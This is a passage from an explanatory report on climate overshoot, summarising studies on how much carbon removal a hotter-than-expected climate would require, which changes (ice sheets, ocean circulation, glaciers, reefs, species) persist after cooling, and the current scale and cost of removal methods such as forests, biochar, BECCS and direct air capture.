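In most such experiments, CO2 simply disappears from the air, but real removal methods have other effects on the climate. A forest is darker than the snowy field it replaces, so it absorbs more sunlight and offsets some of the cooling from the carbon it stores. Fertiliser for bioenergy crops releases nitrous oxide, another greenhouse gas. Machines that filter CO2 from the air take up little land and mostly avoid these problems.

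Harper, Merfort and colleagues (2026), in *Non-CO2 effects of carbon dioxide removal methods influence temperature response*, estimated how much this matters. They built two sets of scenarios, with cumulative emissions by 2100 of 450 billion tonnes of CO2 in one and 650 billion in the other. The scenarios within each set differed in their amount of overshoot and their mix of reforestation, bioenergy with carbon capture, and direct air capture. If temperature depended only on cumulative emissions, all the scenarios in a set would end at the same temperature.

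They ended within 0.05°C of each other globally, and within about 0.15°C in particular regions. The global difference is small partly because warming in some regions cancelled cooling in others. Even 0.05°C of cooling would take about 110 billion tonnes of removal, and it is a sixth of the cooling needed to return from 1.8°C to 1.5°C.

Harper and colleagues attribute the differences to both side effects and the delayed response of the ocean and the carbon cycle, so side effects alone may account for less than 0.05°C. The study used the UVic model and tested mixtures of methods, so it is weak evidence about a programme that relies on a single method, such as planting forests across snowy regions.

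### Planning for more warming than expected

The amount of carbon removal needed depends more on how hot the planet gets than on how well removal works. Most plans are based on the median estimate of warming, which is equally likely to be too high or too low. *Overconfidence in climate overshoot* (Schleussner, Ganti and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens if the climate is more sensitive than these plans assume.

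The researchers chose an emissions pathway that reaches net zero CO2 in 2060 and stays there. They ran it through 2,237 versions of FaIR, a simple climate model that calculates global temperature from emissions without simulating weather. Each version had different settings, such as how strongly the planet warms when CO2 doubles, and together the versions covered the range that the IPCC considers plausible. In the median outcome, warming peaks close to 1.5°C and people don't need to remove more CO2 than they emit.

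The next step was to find out how strongly each version responds to removal. The researchers repeated the runs with a net removal of 20 billion tonnes a year from 2061 to 2100, a rate high enough to make every version cool. For each version, they divided the cooling by the 800 billion tonnes removed. The removal needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100 is then

removal needed = (warming in 2060 − 1.5°C) ÷ cooling per tonne

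and it is zero if warming in 2060 is below 1.5°C. For example, if a version reached 1.7°C in 2060 and cooled by 0.4°C when people removed 800 billion tonnes, it would need 400 billion.

The middle half of the runs needed between 0 and 400 billion tonnes of carbon removal by 2100, or up to 10 billion tonnes a year after 2060. A quarter of the runs needed more than 400 billion tonnes. Most of the removal was needed in runs that had warmed more than expected before net zero. Offsetting further warming after net zero took no more than 200 billion tonnes in 95% of runs.

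A planner who looked only at the median would therefore prepare for no net removal and would be badly unprepared in a quarter of cases. The chance of less warming than expected does not offset this risk, because a cooler planet needs no removal, while a hotter one may need hundreds of billions of tonnes. The IPCC's scenario labels can mislead in the same way. A "high overshoot" pathway exceeds 1.5°C by 0.1–0.3°C in the median outcome, so the real excess could be considerably larger.

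Schleussner and colleagues acknowledge that modellers have little data for calibrating how simple models respond to net-negative emissions, and that the full climate models used for calibration may miss abrupt losses of natural carbon, for instance from thawing permafrost, drying peat or forests killed by fire and drought. The flat10MIP results offer some reassurance about the choice of FaIR. Of the three simple models Sanderson and colleagues tested, FaIR was broadly in line with the full models, while MAGICC and CICERO-SCM cooled more under removal than any of the full models did. However, this agreement doesn't rule out errors from processes that all the models omit.

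Governments count some of the carbon that forests absorb as their own achievement, while scientific models include it in the natural sink. The two methods differ by about 4–7 billion tonnes of CO2 a year. The world could therefore reach net zero according to national reports while still emitting several billion tonnes a year by the definition used in these calculations.

Schleussner and colleagues recommend building the capacity to remove several hundred billion tonnes as insurance against a hotter outcome. If the climate proved less sensitive, the same capacity could lower the temperature further. But if most removal were used to offset continuing emissions, little capacity would be left to respond to greater warming than expected. Without plans for removal, people might never develop the technology. The researchers therefore favour cutting emissions rapidly while investing in removal, but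 warn that removal on this scale may prove unachievable.

Their starting point is now out of date. JPI Climate's *10 Years after the Paris Agreement* (2026) puts the lowest achievable peak at about 1.7°C in the median outcome. An extra 0.2°C would add roughly 440 billion tonnes to the removal needed in every run that already exceeded 1.5°C, and many runs that had needed no removal would need some. By this rough estimate, a quarter of the runs would require more than 800 billion tonnes by 2100, or over 20 billion tonnes a year from 2060, unless cuts in methane and other pollutants provided part of the cooling.

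## What stays changed after the temperature falls?

When the planet cools, heatwaves should ease and Arctic sea ice should recover within decades. Ice sheets take thousands of years to recover and may remain smaller than before, and extinct species never return. A planet that warmed by 3°C and then cooled to 1.5°C of warming would therefore differ from one that stopped at 1.5°C.

*Global consequences of climate overshoot pathways* (Dodds, Vaughan and Hayman, 2024), a study for the UK government, distinguishes four kinds of change. Some changes reverse as the temperature falls, and some reverse over much longer periods. Others show hysteresis, which means they reverse only once the planet has cooled below the temperature that triggered them. The fourth kind occurs when part of the climate system passes a tipping point, a threshold beyond which it changes abruptly and often irreversibly, usually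 because the change reinforces itself.

| Part of the Earth system | What happens once the planet cools | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Heat extremes on land | Ease as the temperature falls | Years to decades |
| Arctic sea ice | Regrows | Years to decades |
| Antarctic sea ice | May keep shrinking before it recovers | Up to several centuries |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | Recovers in several models, with some risk of collapse | Decades to two centuries |
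| Permafrost | Ground can refreeze, but the carbon it released stays lost | Centuries or longer |
| Small, steep glaciers | Mostly regrow | One to several centuries |
| Large polar glaciers | Keep shrinking, then stabilise | Millennia |
| Greenland ice sheet | Loses ice more slowly, then regrows or settles at a smaller size | Tens of thousands of years, or never |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | Parts keep retreating | Tens of thousands of years, or never |
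| Sea level | Keeps rising, but more slowly | Millennia |
| Coral reefs | Can recover only where corals survive | Unknown |
| Extinct species | Do not return | Never |

These times are rough. Many come from only one or two models, and nobody has watched a planet cool after warming this fast.

### Heat and sea ice

Dodds and colleagues compared two scenarios in the UK Earth System Model, which simulates the atmosphere, ocean, vegetation and carbon cycle together. In one scenario, warming never exceeds 1.5°C. In the other, the overshoot scenario, it peaks at 1.9°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. Around 2060, most land is 0.5–1.0°C warmer in the overshoot scenario, and the Arctic is 2.5–4.5°C warmer. By the 2090s, land temperatures are about the same in both scenarios, except in the far north.

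Heat extremes should ease as the average temperature falls, but this study could not confirm it. The researchers ran each scenario only four times, too few to separate changes in extreme heat from natural variability. The simulations in which heatwaves persisted for 1,000 years after net zero do not contradict this, because they did not include removing carbon to cool the planet.

Arctic sea ice refreezes every winter, so its extent depends mostly on recent temperatures. Dodds and colleagues conclude from earlier research that summer ice as a whole has no tipping point and would return within years to decades of cooling. The Barents Sea, north of Norway and Russia, may be an exception, with a regional threshold at about 1.6°C of warming. In their own model runs, the ice had not fully recovered by the end of the century, with 40% of Arctic ice lost in the overshoot scenario and 30% in the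 other.

Smith, Bilge and colleagues (2026), in *Response of ice sheets, sea-ice and sea level in climate stabilisation*, tested larger reversals. They used a version of the same model in which the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets can also change shape. The experiment has three phases:

- **Warming.** People emit about 29 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, which warms the planet by 2°C per century.
- **Zero emissions.** Emissions stop when warming reaches 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 5°C, and stay at zero for 50 years.
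- **Cooling.** People remove about 15 billion tonnes a year, nearly seven times today's rate, which cools the planet by roughly 1°C per century.

Arctic sea ice shrinks as the model warms, stabilises when emissions stop, and regrows along nearly the same path as the model cools. Antarctic sea ice, by contrast, keeps shrinking after emissions stop in every case except 1.5°C, and in the 4°C and 5°C cases it begins to recover only after 150–200 years of carbon removal.

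The likely reason is that the Southern Ocean stores heat at depth during the warm period and releases it later. In the run that cooled from 3°C, the far south suddenly warmed by about 2°C over several decades, around the time the global temperature returned to its pre-industrial level. The smaller overshoot that Dodds and colleagues simulated instead left slightly more Antarctic sea ice in 2100 than the scenario without overshoot, which they attribute to changes in atmospheric circulation. The response over the first few decades is therefore less certain than the long delay after strong warming.

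### Why Greenland may not regrow

The Greenland ice sheet gains mass from snow and loses it by melting and shedding icebergs. Its surface is high, so the air above it is cold. As the ice melts, the surface sinks into warmer air, which causes more melting. Air typically warms by about 6°C for every kilometre of descent, so a surface that has sunk by 500 metres is in air about 3°C warmer, even if the global temperature has returned to its old value. A climate cold enough to preserve the thick ice sheet may therefore be too warm to rebuild it from a thin one, an effect called hysteresis.

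*Stabilizing feedbacks allow for multiple states of the Greenland Ice Sheet* (Andernach, Kapsch and Mikolajewicz, 2026) uses a model of the climate and ice sheets to find the sizes at which the Greenland ice sheet can remain stable. The simulations started with different amounts of Greenland ice and ran for up to 100,000 years in a climate close to the pre-industrial one. The ice sheet settled into one of four states. The largest matches the pre-industrial ice sheet, with about 2.9 million cubic kilometres of ice, enough to raise sea level by about seven metres. The others hold about 50%, 30% and 20% as much.

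Other processes besides the ice sinking into warmer air help produce these stable states. Bare ground absorbs more sunlight than ice, which keeps a small ice sheet from expanding. Rock rises once it carries less ice, which stabilises the ice sheet by lifting the remaining ice into colder air. The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *Stability of the Greenland Ice Sheet* puts the critical volume between 70% and 83% of the pre-industrial volume. Below it, the ice sheet shrinks to the next stable state even if the temperature returns to its pre-industrial level. Reaching the critical volume would mean losing enough ice to raise the sea by 1.2 to 2.1 metres. The researchers have not yet worked out how much warming would cause that loss.

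In model runs by Smith and colleagues, Greenland adds about 0.2 millimetres a year to sea level after emissions stop at 1.5°C of warming, and 2 millimetres a year after they stop at 5°C. At those constant rates, Greenland would take about 6,000 years to raise sea level by 1.2 metres in the first case and 600 years in the second. Real losses could be faster because the model leaves out warm seawater melting glaciers where they enter fjords, a major cause of present ice loss.

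A temperature threshold is the warming that would eventually shrink the ice sheet past its critical volume if the warmth lasted. Crossing that volume quickly can take much more warming. *Multistability and Transient Response of the Greenland Ice Sheet* (2023) identifies two such thresholds, at 0.6°C and 1.6°C of global warming. The planet has already passed the first, but the ice sheet can survive passing a threshold if the temperature falls before too much ice has melted. *Overshooting the critical threshold for the Greenland ice sheet* also concludes that people could still limit the loss, but would have considerably less room to do so if the Arctic keeps warming four times as fast as the planet.

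Cooling soon reduces surface melting, but it takes much longer to stop the overall loss of ice. In the runs by Smith and colleagues, the sea level contribution caused by warming ends only after about 100 years of carbon removal if warming has reached 1.5°C, and after about 200 years if it has reached 3°C. The ice then barely regrows, even when the planet becomes colder than before industrialisation. The researchers saw no abrupt acceleration in melting, and cooling began to reverse the change from every state they simulated. However, their runs last only centuries, so they do not test the long-term states Andernach and colleagues found.

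### Antarctic ice that keeps retreating

Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on rock below sea level. Its grounding line is where the ice lifts off the rock and starts to float. Beyond that line, floating ice shelves slow the flow of ice from inland. If warm water thins a shelf, the ice behind it speeds up and the grounding line retreats. Where the rock slopes downwards inland, retreat exposes thicker ice, which flows into the sea faster and causes further retreat. Scientists call this marine ice sheet instability.

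Mathiot, Jourdain and colleagues (2026), in *Transition to a much warmer climate for the global ocean*, tested whether cooling the ocean would stop the process. They ran a linked model of the ocean and the Antarctic ice sheet for 55 years with late 23rd-century weather from a very high emissions scenario. Melting beneath the ice shelves rose from about 1,200 billion to 15,800 billion tonnes a year. They then switched back to present-day weather for 70 years and simulated the ice sheet alone for another 375.

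The ocean around Antarctica recovered in about 40 years. Sea ice began to form again, which made the coastal water colder, saltier and dense enough to block warmer water from offshore. The ice sheet responded much more slowly. Parts of East Antarctica showed signs of recovery over several centuries, but 14 ice streams, the fast-flowing channels that carry ice to the sea, kept losing mass compared with a simulation without warming. The grounding lines of about half were still moving inland at the end of the 500-year experiment, while the others had stabilised or begun to advance.

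This result is evidence that a short period of extreme warming can have a lasting effect, but it does not show how much warming that would take. The instant return to present-day weather is unrealistic. About half of the melting in the extra-warm period occurred where the model kept ice at a minimum thickness of one metre after it should have disappeared, and this remaining ice also made later regrowth easier. Pine Island Glacier, which other models suggest may be unstable, did not retreat in the simulation.

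*Ice‐Sheet Ocean Interactions and the Reversibility of a Regime Shift* (Reese and Naughten, 2026) supports the idea that the ocean can recover. In its simulations, warm water floods the space beneath the Filchner–Ronne Ice Shelf, but the water there becomes cold again after a period of climate cooling. Some earlier studies found that it stayed warm. Mathiot and colleagues suggest that hysteresis may exist over a range of conditions too narrow for their large temperature changes to reveal.

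Estimates suggest that little warming is needed to trigger large losses of polar ice. *Warming of +1.5 °C is too high for polar ice sheets* (Stokes, Bamber and colleagues, 2025) reviews models, satellite observations and evidence from past warm periods, and gives best estimates of about 1.5°C for Greenland and West Antarctica and 2–3°C for the parts of East Antarctica that rest below sea level. *Mapping tipping risks from Antarctic ice basins under global warming* (2026) finds a first threshold that may be as low as 1–2°C. Beyond it, about 40% of the West Antarctic ice that rests below sea level would eventually collapse. That would raise sea level by roughly two metres, according to *Different Regions of Antarctica Have Distinct Tipping Points for Irreversible Ice Loss* (2026), a summary by the International Cryosphere Climate Initiative.

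Stokes and colleagues argue that even 1.2°C of warming, if it lasts, could cause several metres of sea-level rise over the coming centuries. During the last interglacial, about 129,000 to 116,000 years ago, global temperatures were 0.5–1.5°C above pre-industrial levels and seas were probably several metres higher than today. The comparison is imperfect because changes in Earth's orbit, rather than greenhouse gases, caused that warmth, and estimates of the sea level have become more uncertain over the past decade. Stokes and colleagues suggest that a safe limit is probably close to 1°C or lower, but call this a hypothesis because few studies have tested a climate cooler than today's.

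If they are right, a return to 1.5°C would not be enough to protect the ice sheets. Cooling by a further 0.5°C would take more than a century of net-negative emissions, even at 10 billion tonnes a year. But the retreat is still local. More than three-quarters of Antarctica's grounding line has been stable over the past 30 years, although it has moved inland by more than 40 kilometres in some places, according to ESA's *Antarctica retreat study signals future ice loss* (2026).

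### Sea level rises more slowly, but does not fall back

Sea level rises because seawater expands as it warms and because ice on land melts. Both continue after the air begins to cool. In simulations by Smith and colleagues, water below 2,000 metres was still warming 100 years after carbon removal began. Thermal expansion eventually reversed but did not return to its pre-industrial level during the simulations. After cooling to pre-industrial temperatures from 3°C of warming, twice as much sea-level rise from expansion and ice sheets remained as after cooling from 1.5°C.

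Schleussner and colleagues' central estimate is that sea level will rise about 80 centimetres by 2300 if warming does not overshoot 1.5°C. Each century spent above 1.5°C adds about 40 centimetres. At that rate, an overshoot from 2030 to 2100 would add nearly 30 centimetres. This relationship comes from scenarios in which the temperature declines slowly after its peak, so it may not hold for a much faster reversal or a much hotter peak.

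Cooling still limits sea-level rise. Letting the temperature fall by 0.03–0.04°C per decade, rather than holding it at its peak, avoids about 40 centimetres of rise by 2300 in the central estimate and about 1.5 metres in a high-risk case. Even where the rise is unavoidable, slowing it gives coastal cities more time to build defences or move people.

Antarctica could change these totals considerably, and models do not represent it well. In the model that Smith and colleagues used, the ice sheet starts in its modern state, with Thwaites Glacier already retreating, and adds about 28 centimetres to sea level over 550 years even without human warming. It adds less in the warmer runs because more snow falls on it, but snowfall increases more in this model than in others. The model also leaves out the cracking of ice shelves by meltwater. The low Antarctic contribution in these runs is therefore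 not good evidence that Antarctica would be safe in a warmer climate.

### Mountain glaciers and the rivers below them

*Irreversible glacier change and trough water for centuries after overshooting 1.5 °C* (Schuster, Maussion and colleagues, 2025) simulates more than 200,000 mountain glaciers until 2500. It compares a world that stabilises at 1.5°C with one that reaches 3°C and then cools to 1.5°C. By 2500, the world that overshoots has lost an additional 11% of its 2020 glacier ice, enough to raise the sea by 34 millimetres. The extra loss peaks earlier, at 16%.

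The difference shrinks partly because glaciers also keep losing ice without an overshoot. Even if warming had stopped at 1.2°C, the world's glaciers would lose 30% of their 2020 mass by 2500. Glaciers that shrink rapidly during the overshoot reach a size suited to 1.5°C sooner, so their later losses are smaller.

How quickly a glacier responds depends largely on its slope. Large, relatively flat glaciers in Alaska, Svalbard, the Russian Arctic and around the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets hold about two-thirds of the world's glacier ice, and they do not regrow by 2500. Glaciers on steep mountains in central Europe, Asia, New Zealand and the tropics hold about 5%. They shrink until around 2350, then regrow almost to the size they would have had without the overshoot, which is still smaller than their size today.

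A regrowing glacier stores snow that would otherwise have melted, so rivers carry less water to people downstream than they would if the glacier were stable. Schuster and colleagues call this "trough water", in contrast to the "peak water" that rapid melting produces. The overshoot temporarily lowers annual glacier runoff after 2170 in 31 of the 60 river basins they studied, and glacier regrowth causes the shortage in 24 of those.

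In the worst case, the Rapel Basin in Chile, the overshoot reduces runoff from the glacier area in the dry part of the melt season for more than 300 years. The reduction is at least 50% at its greatest. The results come from one climate model, the only one with suitable scenarios run to 2500, so the global pattern is more reliable than the forecast for any one river. In simpler experiments with constant rain and snowfall, the glaciers eventually reached the same size with or without the overshoot, but those that respond slowly took millennia.

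### Would the Atlantic circulation recover?

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) carries warm surface water north, where it cools, becomes denser and sinks, then flows south at depth. Warming weakens the circulation by making the surface water lighter, and meltwater from Greenland's ice can weaken it further because fresh water is lighter than salt water. If the circulation weakened enough, it would carry less salt north from the tropics, which could keep the northern surface water too fresh to sink. Scientists therefore worry that a collapse might persist after the planet cools.

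In several models, the Atlantic overturning circulation recovers when the climate cools. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland Ice Sheet melt*, warmed a model by as much as 10°C and then cooled it. The circulation became weak enough to count as collapsed by common definitions, but it strengthened promptly during cooling, even though Greenland was still adding meltwater. Mehling, Bellomo and colleagues (2025), in *Impacts and reversibility of meltwater-induced future Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation changes*, also found a recovery in other simulations with added meltwater, where the weakening caused by the meltwater took around two centuries to reverse.

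Jonathan Baker and colleagues simulated extreme increases in greenhouse gases or fresh water in 34 models, and the Atlantic circulation did not collapse in any of them, according to Scimex's *Atlantic Ocean currents that help regulate global temperatures may withstand future warming*.

Philip Holden of the Open University and colleagues reached a more worrying conclusion. Using large sets of simulations, they estimate a 10–23% chance that a collapse would happen even if warming stopped today (reported in Thorsson, 2026, *AMOC collapse may already be locked in, new study suggests*). The estimate depends on how much meltwater is coming off Greenland. Guo and colleagues studied a world that cools, not one where warming only stops, so both results could be right. If they are, cooling soon enough might prevent a collapse that stopping emissions alone would not.

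Most climate models leave out the increase in Greenland's meltwater. *Weak 21st-century AMOC response to Greenland meltwater* (2026) added it to an ocean model detailed enough to represent many of the swirling currents that coarser models miss. Under very high emissions, the added meltwater weakened the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) by only 0.6 million cubic metres per second by 2100, compared with a present flow of roughly 17 million. By 2300, however, the meltwater could increase the projected weakening by up to 40%, according to ICCI's *Greenland Meltwater Increases Future AMOC Weakening* (2026).

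The same amount of meltwater would weaken the circulation more in today's climate than in a much hotter one. That could matter after an overshoot, when Greenland would still be melting as the ocean cooled. Guo and colleagues simulated this combination, and the circulation still recovered. On present evidence, recovery is more likely than permanent collapse, but the models share too many weaknesses to rule out collapse.

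### Regional climates after an overshoot

Even a temporary weakening of the circulation changes regional climates. Schleussner and colleagues used two models to compare worlds that overshot with worlds that stabilised without overshooting. In NorESM, a Norwegian model, the North Atlantic and nearby parts of Europe cooled for a time while the planet as a whole was hotter, then warmed as the circulation recovered. In GFDL, an American model, the effect was smaller, and about a century after peak warming the circulation became stronger than in the world without an overshoot.

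Changes in the Atlantic moved the tropical rain belt, so rainfall differed between the two kinds of simulated worlds long after their global temperatures had converged. In other simulations, the Southern Ocean kept warming relative to the rest of the planet. Cleaner air also affected the climate of South and East Asia.

Neither model included increased meltwater from Greenland, which might slow or suppress the recovery of the Atlantic circulation. Their regional patterns also differed considerably. The results are more useful as evidence that an overshoot has lasting regional effects than as forecasts for particular countries.

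The UK government study found possible effects on the monsoons. At the end of the century, rainfall in parts of the tropics differed by up to 20% between its two scenarios. The overshoot scenario had less rain in the Sahel (the dry region south of the Sahara) and in the early months of the Indian monsoon. These differences were not statistically significant, so they may be due to chance.

The prospect of later cooling is little help to people planning for the next few decades. Schleussner and colleagues estimate that a future decline in temperature would affect today's decisions only for planners looking at least 50 years ahead. Most national adaptation plans cover about 30 years or less. A city building storm drains therefore has to prepare for peak warming, even if it expects temperatures to fall later.

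### Carbon lost from frozen ground and forests

Permafrost is ground that stays frozen all year. It contains plant remains, which decay when the ground thaws and release CO2 and methane. The ground can freeze again after the planet cools, but refreezing does not recover the carbon that has escaped. Dodds and colleagues therefore class the loss of permafrost carbon as irreversible.

Emissions from permafrost and northern peatlands have a modest effect on temperature in the scenarios that Schleussner and colleagues studied. For every century spent above 1.5°C, these emissions add about 0.02°C to warming in 2300, with an upper estimate of 0.04°C. Offsetting 0.02°C would require removing about 44 billion tonnes of CO2. The warming estimate covers gradual changes and could be too low if large areas thawed abruptly.

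Forest fires could add a similar amount. Dodds and colleagues estimate that an overshoot might require removing an extra 40 billion tonnes of CO2 to compensate for fires. They put the threshold for widespread loss of the Amazon rainforest at around 3.5°C, with a range of 2–6°C, though scientists have low confidence in that figure. Further clearing would probably lower the threshold. A forest that survives can regain carbon, but its original mix of plants and animals may take much longer to return.

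### Reefs and species

Researchers use "irreversible" for very different losses. Schuster and colleagues apply it to glaciers that may need centuries or millennia to recover. Stokes and colleagues apply it to ice sheets that would regrow too slowly to matter to people now alive. Greenland's ice sheet could also stay smaller in a pre-industrial climate but regrow in a colder one. Extinction is irreversible in a stricter sense, because no change in the climate can bring a species back.

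Coral reefs could fall into either group. Hot seawater makes corals expel the algae that provide most of their food. The corals turn white, which is called bleaching, and many die if the heat lasts. Marine heatwaves have roughly doubled in frequency since the 1980s. Dodds and colleagues judge that the risk to warm-water reefs is already very high at 1.5°C, and place the reefs' tipping point between 1.5°C and 2°C. An overshoot would therefore add to severe damage that reefs would suffer anyway.

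Ocean acidity also delays recovery. The ocean has become about 40% more acidic since pre-industrial times, which makes it harder for corals and shellfish to build their skeletons and shells. After CO2 in the air begins to fall, seawater chemistry takes decades to centuries to recover. Reefs could rebuild if enough corals survived the heat and acidity, but coral species that had died out would not return.

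On land, species respond to warming by moving towards the poles or uphill. Dodds and colleagues report estimates of how many would lose more than half of the area with a suitable climate:

| Group | At 1.5°C | At 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| Insects | 6% | 18% |
| Plants | 8% | 16% |

The 2°C column is a rough guide to an overshoot that peaks at 1.9°C. A species can lose half of its range without going extinct, and if it survives somewhere, it can spread again when the climate cools. But it has to follow the climate it needs as the planet warms and again as it cools. A plant that spreads slowly may not keep up with either change. Some pollinating insects can move faster than the plants they visit, so an overshoot could separate species that depend on each other, including crops and their pollinators. The study identifies the Amazon, southern Africa and much of Europe as places at risk.

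Species with small ranges are the most likely to go extinct, because a local die-off can eliminate the whole species. Few studies of extinction risk have examined a temperature overshoot, and most calculate suitable ranges from long-term average climates. They leave out the droughts and heatwaves that could kill the last members of a species before the average temperature began to fall.

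## How much carbon can be removed today?

People remove about 2.2 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air each year, about 5% of gross emissions. Almost all of it goes into forests. Novel methods, most of which store carbon for longer, remove about 2 million tonnes a year. These figures come from *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Edwards, Geden and colleagues, June 2026), the third edition of an independent scientific assessment.

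Storing carbon from the air counts as removal only if the storage is durable and adds to what nature would have absorbed anyway. *Introduction* (Geden, Gidden and colleagues, 2026), the assessment's opening chapter, defines "durable" as lasting decades or more. Turning captured CO2 into jet fuel doesn't count, because burning the fuel releases the CO2 again.

The table compares the main methods. Readiness runs from 1 (basic research) to 9 (proven in commercial use). The figures come from three chapters of the same assessment: the volumes from *Current levels of CDR* (Smith, Grassi and colleagues, 2026), the cost and readiness estimates from *Costs and potentials* (Fuss, Lunstrum and colleagues, 2026), and the prices from *Voluntary demand for CDR* (Johnstone, Probst and colleagues, 2026).

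| Method | Readiness | CO2 removed in 2025 (tonnes) | Estimated cost per tonne | Average contract price per tonne, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forests | 8–9 | about 2.2 billion (yearly average, 2014–2023) | $5–53 | $17 |
| Biochar | 7–9 | 1.46 million | $70–360 | $136 |
| Bioenergy with carbon capture | 7–9 | 510,000 | $15–400 | $364 |
| Enhanced weathering | 3–4 (suppliers say 8–9) | 3,800 | $50 to over $300 | $407 |
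| Direct air capture | 4–9, depending on design | 1,500 | $400–2,500 | $593 |
| Adding alkalinity to seawater | 1–9, depending on design | under 4,000 | $100–150, but over $600 for some first projects | $279 |

The volumes are gross, which means they do not subtract the emissions from building plants, running machines and transporting materials. Net removal, which is what matters for the climate, is lower, sometimes much lower.

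### Forests and soils

Trees take in CO2 through photosynthesis and store the carbon in wood, roots and soil. People can store more carbon by planting new forests, letting cleared forests grow back, or managing existing forests to hold more. This takes little energy but a lot of land, often land that could also grow food. China, the United States, the European Union, Brazil and Russia account for 55% of the carbon removed by new and regrowing forests.

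Nobody can measure the global total directly. Trees grow faster because the air contains more CO2, and that extra growth does not count as removal. Researchers therefore estimate the total with bookkeeping models, which combine records of land-use change with typical growth rates for each kind of forest. Three such models give between 1.8 and 2.6 billion tonnes a year. A largely separate estimate, based on government inventories, gives 2.1 billion.

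The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because the bookkeeping models leave out fires, droughts and other disturbances. The total also includes forests that grew back on farmland abandoned for reasons unrelated to the climate, so it overstates deliberate removal. The total has been roughly level since the mid-2010s.

Forests appear cheap partly because cost estimates cover planting and the income that landowners give up, but usually not monitoring or arranging contracts. Costs also rise as projects move on to more valuable land. Fuss and colleagues report that forests could remove up to 0.9 billion extra tonnes a year at a carbon price of zero, and up to 2.1 billion at $100 a tonne.

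Farmers can store carbon in soil by ploughing less, changing their crops or adding organic fertiliser. Cost estimates range from $105 a tonne to a saving of $45 a tonne when better soil raises yields enough to pay for the work. Governments report that croplands and grasslands absorb about 500 million tonnes a year, but Smith and colleagues leave this out of the total because they cannot separate the effect of farming practices from natural uptake. Restoring drained peatland can eventually store carbon too, but many rewetted sites emit greenhouse gases, mainly methane, for at least the first 20 years.

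### Biochar

When a plant rots or burns, most of its carbon returns to the air. Heating the plant with little or no oxygen (pyrolysis) turns part of the carbon into biochar, a solid like charcoal that decays much more slowly. Producers usually mix it into soil. Biochar made from crop or sawmill waste needs no extra land, but other industries want the same waste.

Biochar is fairly easy to measure. Producers weigh it and test its carbon content, then use its composition and the soil temperature to estimate how fast it will decay. In 2025, they made about 540,000 tonnes, containing carbon equivalent to about 1.46 million tonnes of CO2. Net removal is 60–92% of the CO2 captured, after subtracting decay and emissions from production.

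About two-thirds of that carbon came from wood. The trees had usually taken it from the air in earlier years, so making the biochar kept it stored for longer but did not remove more CO2 in 2025. Adding this share to the forest total could count some of the same carbon twice.

Some companies bury plant waste without heating it, in places where it decays very slowly. This method removed about 50,000 tonnes in 2025, 21 times as much as in 2023. It now removes more than direct air capture, enhanced weathering and all ocean methods combined.

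### Bioenergy with carbon capture

In bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS), a facility turns crops, wood or organic waste into electricity, heat or fuel, captures the CO2 released, and injects it deep underground.

All three facilities operating in 2025 are in the United States and make ethanol. Fermentation gives off almost pure CO2, so capturing it is relatively cheap. In the exhaust of a wood-fired power station, CO2 is mixed with much more nitrogen, and separating it uses energy that the plant could have sold. Fuss and colleagues report modelled costs for 2030 of $150–290 a tonne for converted biomass power stations and $300–470 for plants that burn waste.

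Operators can meter the CO2 they inject, but net removal depends on which other emissions they count. If they assume an ethanol plant would have operated anyway and count only the emissions from capture and injection, net removal is 2–13% below the gross figure. Including the emissions from clearing land, growing the crop and making the ethanol can turn net removal into net emissions. In one estimate that Smith and colleagues cite, the whole system emits 1.68 tonnes of CO2 for every tonne it captures. Replacing the fossil fuels used in ethanol production would improve this balance considerably.

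There are so few facilities that one fault can lower the global total. The largest, in Decatur, Illinois, stopped injecting CO2 in October 2024 after fluid was found to have moved within the storage rock, and restarted in September 2025. Mainly because of this, removal by BECCS fell from 610,000 tonnes in 2023 to 510,000 in 2025. Removal would have reached about 800,000 tonnes if the facility had run throughout.

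### Direct air capture

Direct air capture removes CO2 from ordinary air, in which only about one molecule in 2,300 is CO2. A tonne of CO2 is spread through roughly 1.25 million cubic metres of air. The process has four steps:

1. **Capture.** Fans move air past a solid sorbent, whose surface binds CO2, or through a liquid solvent that absorbs it.
2. **Heating.** Heat releases the CO2 as a concentrated stream, so that the plant can use the sorbent or solvent again. Solid sorbents typically need about 100°C. The leading liquid design turns the CO2 into solid calcium carbonate, which it then heats to about 900°C.
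3. **Compression.** Compressors squeeze the gas into a dense fluid, at a cost of about $10–30 a tonne.
4. **Injection.** A pipeline carries the CO2 to a well, which injects it into porous rock beneath a layer that it cannot pass through. In some volcanic rock, it reacts to form solid minerals. Storage on land usually costs less than $25 a tonne.

Most of the expense is in the first two steps. Removing one billion tonnes a year would increase world energy demand by around 5–6%, so the source of the energy matters greatly. The two largest sources of verified removal, Orca and Mammoth in Iceland, belong to the Swiss company Climeworks and run on geothermal energy. Even with renewable energy, published estimates of net removal range from 23% to 90% of the CO2 captured.

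Most published costs are per tonne of CO2 captured, before subtracting the plant's own emissions. If a plant captured CO2 for $600 a tonne and emitted a quarter of a tonne for each tonne captured, each net tonne removed would cost $800. Many estimates also leave out the cost of compression, transport and storage.

Direct air capture is easier to measure than most methods because operators can meter the CO2 going underground. The Orca and Mammoth plants together removed about 1,500 tonnes in 2025, based on data up to October, which is less than half the 4,000 tonnes a year that Orca alone was expected to capture. The 2025 total is still 18 times the 2023 figure, which Smith and colleagues revised down sharply after registry data showed that Orca had run far below capacity.

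Clean power can also be hard to obtain. CarbonCapture, an American company, paused a large project in Wyoming because, it said, it was competing with data centres and cryptocurrency firms for clean electricity, according to *Demonstration and upscaling* (Nemet, Edwards and colleagues, 2026).

### Enhanced weathering

Rain absorbs CO2 from the air and becomes slightly acidic. When it reaches rocks such as basalt, the CO2 reacts with the minerals to form bicarbonate, which rivers carry to the sea. This is part of the same natural thermostat that takes hundreds of thousands of years to remove CO2. Enhanced weathering speeds up the reaction by crushing the rock to expose more surface and spreading it on fields. The fields can keep producing food, and yields may rise, but grinding and transporting the rock takes energy and accounts for most of the cost.

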